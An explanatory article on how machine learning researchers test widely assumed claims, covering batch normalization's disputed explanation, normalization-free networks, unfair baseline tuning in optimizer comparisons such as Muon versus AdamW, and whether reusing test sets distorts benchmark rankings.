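# Testing What Machine Learning Researchers Consider Obvious

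## What an obvious belief is and how experiments test one

Machine learning builds programs by fitting them to data instead of writing their rules by hand. Its researchers learn mostly by experiment, but no group has time to check everything its experiments depend on. Each project therefore starts from claims taken from earlier papers, from colleagues, or from the researchers' own sense of how such systems must behave. An obvious belief is a claim that most researchers in an area hold confidently and see no need to test directly. "Obvious" describes how researchers treat the claim, not whether it is true, and many obvious beliefs probably are true.

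Showing that a belief was obvious takes care, because people who know a result tend to remember having expected it (hindsight bias). The best evidence is writing from before the test, especially sentences that state the claim as background. In *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research*, Chang and Lipson (2019) collected several widely held claims that they considered false, and their examples help separate four kinds of belief.

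Some obvious beliefs concern why a method works. To test one, an experimenter has to change the supposed cause and leave the rest of the method alone. Others concern whether one method is better than another. Chang and Lipson's example is the belief that attention, the mechanism at the core of today's language models, beats convolution, the older mechanism of image networks. Testing this takes a fair comparison, with equal effort spent on both methods. A belief can also concern what a measurement shows. Researchers treat a score on held-back examples as a measure of performance on new data, which assumes that nobody used those examples to choose between versions of the program. Chang and Lipson list this assumption too. To test such a belief, an experimenter usually has to try the measurement on a case where the right answer is already known, or repeat it with fresh material. Finally, some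 beliefs concern how a result carries over to new conditions, such as the belief that image datasets represent the images found in the wild, or that a finding about a small model holds for a large one. Only repeating the work under the new conditions can settle these.

Papers often combine a claim about what is better with a claim about why, as in "This method trains faster because it does such-and-such." Readers easily take evidence for the first claim as evidence for the second. This happened with batch normalization, one of the most widely used techniques in the field.

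### Training a network and comparing two of them

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. Researchers call the results activations. Training starts from random weights. The program takes a small group of examples, called a minibatch, computes the network's answers and measures their error as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. After thousands or millions of steps, the network is a trained model. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller, more specific dataset.

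Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, usually applied to examples that were absent from training. A score means little alone, so they compare it with that of a baseline, a simpler or older method. Two training runs will end with somewhat different scores even if they differ only in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples.

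This variation limits what a comparison can detect. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. Suppose accuracy varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and a researcher trains five copies of each of two methods. If the true difference is 0.2 points, a conventional significance test will detect it only about one time in ten. Detecting it 80% of the time, the customary target, would take about a hundred runs of each method. A null result, in which the test finds no clear effect, is therefore informative only if the test could have detected an effect large enough to matter.

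Researchers usually test claims about causes with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see whether that part causes the effect credited to it. An ablation needs a control condition, a version of the experiment that is the same in every respect except the supposed cause. This is easy to arrange with neural networks, because a researcher can build two that differ only in the part being tested and share even the random seed. It is harder with people, who differ from one another in many ways, and those who choose to try a new tool may already differ from those who decline it. A randomized trial deals with this by assigning people or tasks to conditions by chance, so that differences in outcome can be attributed to the condition. The trial still needs enough observations for adequate statistical power, and each one takes somebody's time.

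### Batch normalization and its explanation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced an extra step between the layers of a network. For each activation x, the step computes the mean μ and the variance σ² of that activation over the current minibatch and replaces x by

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Over the minibatch, the activation now has mean 0 and variance 1. A second formula, y = γx̂ + β, stretches and shifts the result. The network learns γ and β along with its weights, so it can undo the normalization where undoing it lowers the loss. After training, fixed averages replace the minibatch statistics, and the answer for one image no longer depends on the other images in its batch.

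A leading image classifier reached its previous accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in 14 times fewer training steps.

Ioffe and Szegedy credited the gain to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift, the change in the distribution of a network's activations that results from changes in its weights during training. They reasoned that each layer learns from the outputs of the layers below it, so it must readjust whenever a training step changes those lower layers. With an S-shaped activation function, inputs can also drift to the flat ends of the curve, where the gradient is close to zero and learning stalls. They expected that keeping the mean and variance of the inputs steady would reduce both problems.

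Faster training supports this explanation only if nothing else about the method could have caused the speedup. Ioffe and Szegedy themselves named other useful properties, including that gradients depend less on the scale of the weights. Researchers nonetheless adopted the explanation along with the method. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credited them with having "identified an important problem" and offered another technique to remove it. Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, still called this explanation the "most widespread idea" about why the method works.

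### The noise experiment

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation itself in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained a VGG network, a fairly simple image model, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. With batch normalization, the network trained much faster and reached 83% accuracy on test images, compared with 80% without it. In an initial comparison, the mean and variance of the activations were only marginally steadier in the normalized network, which fit poorly with the accepted explanation.

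Then they deliberately reintroduced the shift in a third network. They kept its batch normalization but added random noise to every activation immediately afterwards. The noise had a nonzero mean and a variance other than one, and its distribution changed at each training step, so the distribution of inputs to each unit in the next layer changed too. The activations in this network were less stable than those in the network with no normalization at all. If batch normalization helped by keeping inputs stable, this network should have lost the benefit. It trained almost as well as the ordinary batch-normalized network, and both did far better than the plain network.

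The noise made almost no difference, so a sceptic could reply that it was too weak to matter. As a control, Santurkar and colleagues added the same amount of noise to the plain network, which then could not train at all.

So the experiment rules out, for this network, the claim that batch normalization works by keeping the mean and variance of layer inputs steady. It doesn't rule out that the shift in those inputs matters. The control shows that unstable inputs can ruin training without normalization, so batch normalization might help by making a network tolerant of the shift. Fresh random noise also differs from the gradual drift that training produces, although it is hard to see why drift would do damage when strong noise does not. The shift can also be defined in ways other than by the mean and variance of the inputs.

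Santurkar and colleagues tested that last point with a second measure. They computed one layer's gradient, G, at the current weights, then updated only the layers below it and recomputed the gradient on the same minibatch, giving G′. The distance ‖G − G′‖ measures how much the changes below alter the layer's next update. If batch normalization works by reducing covariate shift, it should reduce this distance. In the image network, the distance was similar or larger with batch normalization. The contrast was starkest in a 25-layer linear network trained on artificial data. Without batch normalization, the network showed almost no shift. With it, G and G′ were almost uncorrelated, yet the network learned better.

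Some supporters of the concept proposed another definition. *An Internal Covariate Shift Bounding Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) offers a new measure and argues for controlling the shift instead of eliminating it, because a network whose gradients have vanished has no shift but does not train effectively. That may be right, but it differs from the claim researchers had been repeating, and a concept that gets a new measure after each failed test is difficult to refute. The older version also persisted. Five years after the noise experiment, *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* (2023) introduced internal covariate shift as "a known issue" for deep networks, though it went on to describe the dispute.

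### The replacement explanation

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization helps by making the loss smoother, not by reducing the shift. The loss is like a landscape over all possible weights, and training is like a walk downhill. Batch normalization, they argued, makes the slope change less abruptly, so the gradient at one point remains a good guide further along and the program can safely take larger steps. Early in training, the gradients along the direction of a step varied close to a hundred times less with batch normalization.

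They backed this with a proof. When batch normalization is added after one layer, the squared gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's outputs is at most (γ/σ)² times the difference between the squared gradient in the plain network and the sum of two terms that are never negative. The bound holds for one added step at one moment of training, with γ and β treated as constants. They also tried other normalizations, which divide activations by different averages of their size. Training was comparable and smoothness was similar, although the input distributions shifted more than in a network with no normalization.

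Finding out whether smoothness holds elsewhere takes replication, which means testing the same claim again with new data, models or implementations. Reproduction is narrower and means rerunning a study with its own code and data to see whether the same numbers come out. Some authors swap the two words. The position paper *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction and points out that a result that can be reproduced may still not replicate, because code can return the same number every time and still contain an error or describe a special case.

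Santurkar and colleagues had left out residual networks, in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past it, because the shortcuts seem to bring some of the same benefits as batch normalization and would have made the comparison harder to interpret. *PyHessian* (2019) measured the curvature of the loss landscape directly in these networks. Removing the shortcuts made the landscape rough, but removing batch normalization did not, although it made training harder, as expected. In one comparison, the largest curvature was 100 without batch normalization and 150 with it, the opposite of what the smoothness account predicts.

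One well-designed experiment on a small network refuted the accepted explanation, but researchers have not agreed on a replacement. Kohler and colleagues had suggested that batch normalization helps by letting training adjust the length and direction of the weights separately. Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Thinking the Effectiveness of Batch Normalization and Beyond*, asked whether smoothness is enough to explain the effect.

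### Networks without normalization layers

Researchers also came to consider it obvious that deep networks need some kind of normalization layer. This is a belief about what works, so one good counterexample refutes its strict form. Brock, De and colleagues (2021) provided one for image networks in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*. They trained networks without normalization to 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet, then the best result without extra training data, by limiting the size of each gradient relative to the size of the weights it would change.

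Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, moved the question to transformers, the design behind current language models. Transformers mostly use layer normalization, which takes its mean and variance from the activations of a single token (a word fragment or a patch of an image) instead of from the minibatch, or a simplified form called RMSNorm that skips the mean. Zhu and colleagues noticed that in trained transformers the outputs of these layers, plotted against their inputs, often trace an S-shaped curve. They replaced each layer with such a curve, which they called Dynamic Tanh:

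DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β,

where α is one learned number that sets the horizontal scale. The formula uses no mean and no variance, and it treats every activation separately.

| Network and measure | Layer replaced | With normalization | With Dynamic Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet accuracy | Layer normalization | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, training loss (lower is better) | RMSNorm | 1.59 | 1.60 |
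| LLaMA 70B, training loss (lower is better) | RMSNorm | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy | Batch normalization | 76.2% | 68.9% |
| VGG19, ImageNet accuracy | Batch normalization | 72.7% | 71.0% |

It is reasonable to treat transformers as performing equally well with and without these layers, since a gap of 0.2 points is too small to draw a conclusion from without knowing how much scores vary between seeds. Equal performance is enough to refute the belief that transformers need these layers. In the language models, the swap also required an extra learned scale at the input and a starting value of α chosen for each model size.

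In ablations, ViT-B reached 61.0% accuracy without the S-shaped curve before its training collapsed, and removing α lowered its accuracy from 82.5% to 81.1%. During training, α stayed close to one divided by the standard deviation of the incoming activations, the factor by which a normalization layer would have multiplied them. Training therefore restored part of the function of the layer that Zhu and colleagues had removed. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) supports this by deriving Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm with a simplifying step.

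*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that Derf, a curve related to Dynamic Tanh, outperforms both Dynamic Tanh and layer normalization on images, speech and DNA sequences. But *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) shows by theory and measurement that gradients grow much faster with depth when such curves replace layer normalization, which could make training more sensitive to the network's design and starting values.

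These results don't establish why batch normalization works. In the last two rows of the table, where the substitute replaced batch normalization, accuracy fell, by more than seven points in ResNet-50. Zhu and colleagues ran those networks with the settings of the batch-normalized versions, so tuning might narrow the gap. So far, batch normalization seems to do something in these older image networks that an S-shaped curve does not.

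### Speculation and exploration presented as findings

Batch normalization became the standard example in an argument about how the field does research. In a prize lecture at the field's largest conference in December 2017, Ali Rahimi called machine learning "alchemy" and said of batch normalization that "we know almost nothing about it" (quoted in a University of British Columbia reading group's slides on *Batch Normalization*, 2021). In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht and Rahimi (2017) explained that by "alchemy" they meant a method that gets practical results, and that they worried about the growing gap between those results and anyone's understanding of them. LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the charge insulting and wrong, arguing that in the history of technology, working inventions have almost always come before the theory.

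Batch normalization supports LeCun in one respect, since it shows that an invention can come before its theory. The method has lasted, and Ioffe and Szegedy received a Test of Time award of their own in July 2025, with their original explanation still in dispute. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) made the narrower complaint that the inventors had presented a guess as the theory. They observed that the 2015 paper seems to state technical facts about internal covariate shift but never specifies how to measure the change in distribution, so readers cannot tell whether the claim is true. Later authors then repeated it as "well-known". Lipton and Steinhardt also criticized their own work. Steinhardt had once attributed a weakness of certain systems to the large number of features in their data without testing this by experiment. As a better model,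 they cited the paper that introduced dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. That paper confines its long speculation about a parallel with sexual reproduction to a section labelled "Motivation".

Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint about missing ablations also bears directly on obvious beliefs. When a paper proposes several changes at once and reports one improvement, readers believe that every change was necessary. The 2012 image-recognition paper that set off the deep learning boom combined several techniques without ablations, and some of them turned out to be unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledged that waiting for ablations might not have been worth it in that case, because the result was so important and the computing so expensive. They answered that in many cases the extra work is a few days of experiments and more careful writing.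 The noise experiment used a small network and a small dataset, which supports their answer.

Herrmann and colleagues extended the criticism from explanations to results. They distinguish exploratory research, which looks for patterns and forms hypotheses, from confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis using a design, with both fixed in advance. They argue that most machine learning experiments are exploratory but presented as confirmatory. A team tries many variants of its new method, keeps the one that scores best, and reports the comparison as if it had been planned from the start. A significance test added at the end is largely invalid because it doesn't account for the discarded variants. The team also knows its own method better than the rivals and has a strong incentive to publish a win. Herrmann and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for predicting survival times in which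 the choice of datasets and scoring rules could move any method, even a simple baseline, to almost any rank.

They want more open exploration, honestly labelled, along with replications and "neutral" comparisons by people who have no new method to promote. They also warn against expecting too much of such comparisons, because statistical tests assume a random sample from a defined population, and nobody has defined the population of datasets that a benchmark is supposed to sample. Their paper supports its argument with examples rather than a survey. They write that "we do not know how much" of the published research would fail to replicate.

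## Reported improvements that shrink when the baseline is tuned

The selection that Herrmann and colleagues criticize affects even a team with a single idea, because every method has hyperparameters, which are settings that somebody must choose before training begins, such as the learning rate or minibatch size. Tuning means training with different hyperparameters and keeping the ones that score best.

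Papers that introduce a method usually report that it beats its predecessors, and when many papers report this, it seems obvious that newer methods are better. But if researchers tuned the new method and not the baseline in every comparison, the results all share the same error, and their agreement adds little evidence.

### How unequal tuning creates a gain

Suppose a team invents a training method and tries many settings because it doesn't know which work best. For the older method, it copies the settings from an earlier publication, which may have used a different model or dataset. It then compares the best run of the new method with the only run of the old one. Searching for good settings is a normal part of getting a new method to work, so this uneven comparison can happen without dishonesty.

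Suppose the two methods are equally good, and the accuracy of every run follows the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The team runs the new method 20 times and the old one once. Each of the 21 runs is equally likely to score highest, so the new method's best run beats the old method's only run with probability 20/21, or 95%. The best of the 20 runs scores on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the average reported gain is 0.93 points.

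| Runs of new method | Runs of old method | Chance that the new method looks better | Average apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 points |
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 0.58 points |
| 20 | 1 | 95% | 0.93 points |
| 20 | 5 | 80% | 0.35 points |
| 20 | 20 | 50% | 0 points |

Rerunning the winner with fresh seeds would expose this error, because its average would fall back to the common mean. That check stops working once the settings themselves affect accuracy. Suppose accuracy also varies between settings with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The total spread is then √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.3 points, and the best of 20 settings scores about 2.4 points above the mean. Lucky seeds account for less than 0.4 points of that. The other 2.1 points remain after any number of reruns, and a significance test will correctly find that they are not noise, but they come from the search. If the old method's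 copied settings are merely average for the new task, it would gain just as much from a search of its own.

### Earlier retests

Researchers in several areas have tuned older models as carefully as newer ones and found that the reported improvements shrank or disappeared. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis and colleagues, 2017) used an automatic search to tune several language model designs. The standard LSTM, a design from the 1990s, outperformed the newer ones and set records on two common test collections. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by training one network to fool another. With enough tuning and restarts, most variants reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the original.

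In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, changing only the random seed can produce a difference in results. Henderson and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms.

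In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues put more than 40 published transformer modifications into one codebase and trained them with one recipe at about 220 million parameters (adjustable weights). Most of the gains disappeared or were no larger than the variation between seeds. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the test with 19 newer modifications and a baseline of 1.2 billion parameters. Three seeds of the baseline averaged 48.3% on twelve tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. After a correction for making 19 comparisons, only two modifications were significantly better, by 0.9 and 0.7 points, and five were significantly worse. At 3 billion parameters, training with one of the two better modifications broke down on all three seeds.

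### Optimizers that claimed to beat AdamW

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Most language models of recent years were trained with AdamW. For each weight w, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient, and at each step it applies

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w,

where η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny constant and λ, the weight decay, pulls the weight towards zero. Muon, its best-known challenger, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. It averages the gradients into a matrix M, factors this as M = UΣVᵀ and moves the weights along UVᵀ. Dropping Σ, which holds the strength of each direction in M, stops a few strong directions from dominating the step.

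Papers introducing new optimizers commonly claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. A speedup of 2 means AdamW needs twice as much text to reach the same loss. If that figure were right, switching would save a developer close to half the cost of training. Yet few developers had switched by 2025. The notable exception was the developer of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model trained with a form of Muon. Developers may have found the claims less convincing than researchers did.

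In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) retested the claims by comparing eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter, which a 2022 study had found best for a fixed computing budget.

For each optimizer, the researchers started from settings close to those in its original paper. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, trained a model with each value on a grid, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the hyperparameters until no single change helped. For AdamW they tuned eight, including the learning rate, weight decay and batch size. In one example, a longer warm-up (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises) and a smaller batch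 lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263.

Wen and colleagues did this in six combinations of model size and data. In six more, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale. At 1.2 billion parameters even this took too much compute, so they predicted the settings with a formula fitted to the earlier results.

Several papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. On a model of 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers. Giving all optimizers the same settings would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, another optimizer that adjusts each weight separately.

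Against the tuned baseline, no optimizer exceeded a speedup of 1.4. Optimizers that treat weights as matrices, such as Muon and SOAP, reached about 1.3 on models up to 520 million parameters, and the others stayed below 1.2 on average. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's speedup fell to about 1.1. With the most data, the Muon model averaged 67.0% on ten benchmarks and the AdamW model 67.2%. These speedups measure savings in training text, not time. Wen and colleagues say matrix methods add under 10% more computation per step when well programmed, but an extra 10% would cancel a speedup of 1.1.

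Sophia, one of the optimizers with a claimed twofold speedup, gave no significant speedup below half a billion parameters, even though its inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate. Wen and colleagues traced the difference to the inventors' code, which did not fully shuffle the training text. This lowered the best learning rate for AdamW. A tuned baseline can therefore still be weak if something else in the experiment limits its performance.

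Such corrections don't always reach the literature. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in a position paper calling for a conference track for refutations, describe a published optimizer that had been compared with a badly tuned baseline. The researcher who discovered this said the field would not value a paper about it, and reported it only on Twitter.

### Disagreement among the retests

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similar comparison at the same time, training 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters. They also tuned every method and found that several beat AdamW, but their winners were different. AdEMAMix and MARS, which adjust each weight separately, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to batch size, because averaging gradients over time, as AdEMAMix and MARS do, helps most when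 small batches make the gradients noisy. The most heavily tuned runs of Semenov and colleagues used batches of up to about 0.1 million tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. In the larger runs, where batch sizes were closer, the two groups still used different learning rates. Careful tuning evidently does not settle a ranking when the winner depends on conditions that each group chose to suit its hardware.

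Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) challenge the decline with scale more directly in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly at 190 million parameters, then scaled the learning rate by a rule derived for each optimizer and reduced the weight decay in proportion to the network's width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and a third matrix method, Shampoo, kept a speedup of about 1.4 times up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works for AdamW, its speedup at the largest size fell below 1.1 times.

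Qiu and colleagues also explain why these figures are so fragile. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, roughly as compute to the power −0.05, so a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in estimated compute. A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore wipe out a 1.4× speedup.

This is a serious objection to the figure of 1.1, because at 1.2 billion parameters Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings against a full search only for AdamW. Those settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. If the predictions were worse for Muon, then Muon was less well tuned than AdamW at that size, the reverse of the usual bias. That can't fully explain the smaller speedup, which had already fallen from 1.4 to 1.3 at the sizes where they tuned everything directly.

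Some of the same researchers then tried to prevent the decline. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) introduced Hyperball, which keeps constant the overall size of each weight matrix and each update. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30% more efficient than AdamW, while ordinary Muon was about 10% more efficient. They also report that Muon with Hyperball reached a lower loss than AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but they chose the settings for both runs by hand, so that result has the weakness their first study exposed.

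In *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gain came from the new rule itself. They recorded how far Hyperball turned each weight matrix at every step, then adjusted ordinary Muon's learning rate at each step to produce the same turn. Muon's loss curve then largely resembled Hyperball's, and the reverse experiment gave a similar result. Much of Hyperball's effect can therefore be reproduced by changing ordinary Muon's learning-rate schedule. Trying a few learning rates would not have found that schedule, however, so Hyperball may still be a useful way to get it.

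*Tune the Baseline First* (November 2026) reported on another refinement of Muon, one that scales the weight decay during training instead of holding it constant. In small models, about 90% of the gain disappeared once the product of learning rate and weight decay was tuned just as carefully for the constant version. The share of the original gain that remained grew from about 10% to 21% as the number of active parameters rose eightfold. Small experiments with tuned baselines can therefore underrate a method as well as overrate it.

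### Which gains survived

The reported twofold speedups shrink when the baseline is tuned, but Muon and its relatives still need less training text. To match them, the tuned baseline needs about 1.3 to 1.4 times as much text in models of a few hundred million parameters, and somewhere between 1.1 and 1.4 times as much at around a billion, depending on how the settings are scaled.

Evidence from larger models favours Muon but is less controlled. Wen, Hall and colleagues had fitted a trend to their first 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active for any one token. Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW and stayed stable at large batch sizes where AdamW deteriorated. But instead of tuning each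 optimizer separately, they chose learning rates that make the average change in the weights equally large for every optimizer, a rule that Qiu and colleagues consider wrong for Muon. Benchmark scores were mixed. In the largest model, Muon with a doubled batch size scored 63.5% on coding against AdamW's 59.0%, but 80.8% on mathematics against 84.0%.

A lower loss in pretraining, the long first stage on general text, might also fail to carry over to the fine-tuned model that people use. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW do better after fine-tuning than models pretrained with Muon, and that larger models reach this point at a lower ratio of data to parameters. Nobody has yet reconciled this with *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training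 Stages* (2026), in which Muon did better at 1.2 billion parameters and eight times the Chinchilla amount of data. With AdamW as the fine-tuning optimizer in both cases, the model pretrained with Muon scored 30.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 27.8% for the one pretrained with AdamW, and it also led on the other three benchmarks.

### Why equal tuning budgets can also be unfair

The natural remedy for unequal tuning is to give each method the same number of trials. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) did this for the optimizers Muon and AdamW, trying 23 settings of each on very small language and image models. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. But they caution that searches with the same number of trials can still differ in how well they cover the useful settings and how long they take. With the basic implementation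 they used, Muon processed data at 34 to 47% of AdamW's speed, so its 23 trials took two to three times as long. When they compared the optimizers at equal training time instead of equal data, AdamW did better on both language models and Muon did better on both image tasks.

A method with many hyperparameters also needs more trials than a method with few, and years of use have shown which settings work well for an old method, an advantage that trial counts leave out. Akhtar and colleagues estimated the effect of running only a few trials by drawing candidates at random from each pool. With one draw, the expected result was 13.7% worse than the best in the pool for Muon and 7.5% worse for AdamW. With ten draws, both shortfalls were below 1%. On the language models, Muon's lead at equal data was only 3 to 4.5%, so someone who can run only one trial might do better with AdamW, even though Muon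 wins after a full search.

Zhao and colleagues also treated their transformer modifications equally, but by giving them all the same settings and tuning none of them. They acknowledge that the modifications that failed to train might have worked with tuning. Their results show which modifications an engineer can add to an existing training recipe without retuning it, but not how well each could perform if tuned.

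Wen and colleagues instead tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time until no change improved the result. This compares optimizers near their best, although it can miss a good combination of settings. It is impractical for the largest models, whose developers may get only one full training run. They must carry settings over from smaller models, so choosing an optimizer also means choosing a rule for scaling its settings.

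## Whether reusing test sets spoils benchmark rankings

Even when researchers tune every method equally, they usually compare the results on a public test set that many earlier papers have used. This reuse breaks the assumption that the test examples play no part in choosing the model. Chang and Lipson observed that researchers have little reason to publish a method with a worse test score, so the community in effect uses its test sets for tuning.

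The obvious belief was that after years of tuning against the same examples, much of the published ranking would reflect the quirks of those examples, a problem known as overfitting to the test set. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), a blog post about the problem, described unreliable leaderboards as "a widely observed phenomenon" in machine learning competitions.

### Why theory predicts trouble

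Call a model's accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar examples its true accuracy. If researchers choose k models without looking at the test set and then score them all on its n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every score lies within

√( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

of the true accuracy. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model and 2.5 points for ten thousand models. Sheer numbers do little harm.

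The guarantee fails once earlier scores influence later models. For example, someone who knows nothing about the subject could cheat on a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. They submit 1,000 sheets of random answers, each of which scores close to 50%. They then flip every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so all the sheets do slightly better than chance on these questions. Finally, they answer each question by majority vote among the sheets. The combined sheet scores about 60%, but it would still get 50% on new questions.

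Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) state in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that, in two-way classification, k evaluations on a test set of n questions can in the worst case inflate a score by an amount proportional to √(k/n). Hiding the questions doesn't prevent this, because a person can cheat using only the scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warned in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that repeated reuse can easily cause overfitting, and proposed an algorithm that provably avoids it.

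### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The direct way to find out whether this had happened was to score existing models on new examples. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10 in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and one for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

For CIFAR-10, the team drew 2,000 pictures from the larger collection that the original came from and matched the keywords behind each class. Two graduate students on the team labelled them according to the original instructions. For ImageNet, the team searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from a similar period. At least ten paid online workers looked at each candidate, and the share who accepted it as an example of its class became its selection frequency. The team then picked ten pictures for each of the 1,000 classes so that the selection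 frequencies matched those of the original images. They ran dozens of models, from methods that predate deep learning to the best of 2018, on both the old and new sets.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

| Test set and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
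|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance can't explain drops this large, since a sample of 10,000 images leaves an error of about one point. Either the models had overfitted to the original images or the new images were harder. If overfitting were the main cause, the later models should have lost the most, because they came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test set, and their lead over older models should have shrunk. Instead, a line fitted through the models showed that each extra point of accuracy on the original images came with 1.7 points on the new images for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

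The slope is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how one measures progress. Between the two CIFAR-10 models in the table, the error rate fell by a factor of seven on the old images (from 11.5% to 1.6%) but by a factor of five on the new ones (from 22.5% to 4.5%), so by that measure progress was smaller on the new images. The stable order of the models doesn't depend on how one measures progress, but Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the order intact.

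### An error in how the new images were chosen

If the new images were harder, something in the careful copying process must have made them so. Selection frequency, or how often workers accepted an image, clearly mattered. When Recht and colleagues built another version from the images with the highest selection frequency, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original ImageNet images.

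Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the matching. Ten workers give only a rough measure of how recognizable a picture is. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their pictures for quality, while the new candidates came from a raw pool with many poor examples. A picture from the raw pool that seven of ten workers accept may well be a poor one that happened to get generous workers. The same count for an ImageNet picture is more likely to be an underestimate. Matching the counts therefore produced a set of pictures that were harder to recognize than their counts suggested. A team makes the same mistake when it picks the best of 20 training runs by a noisy score and then trusts that score.

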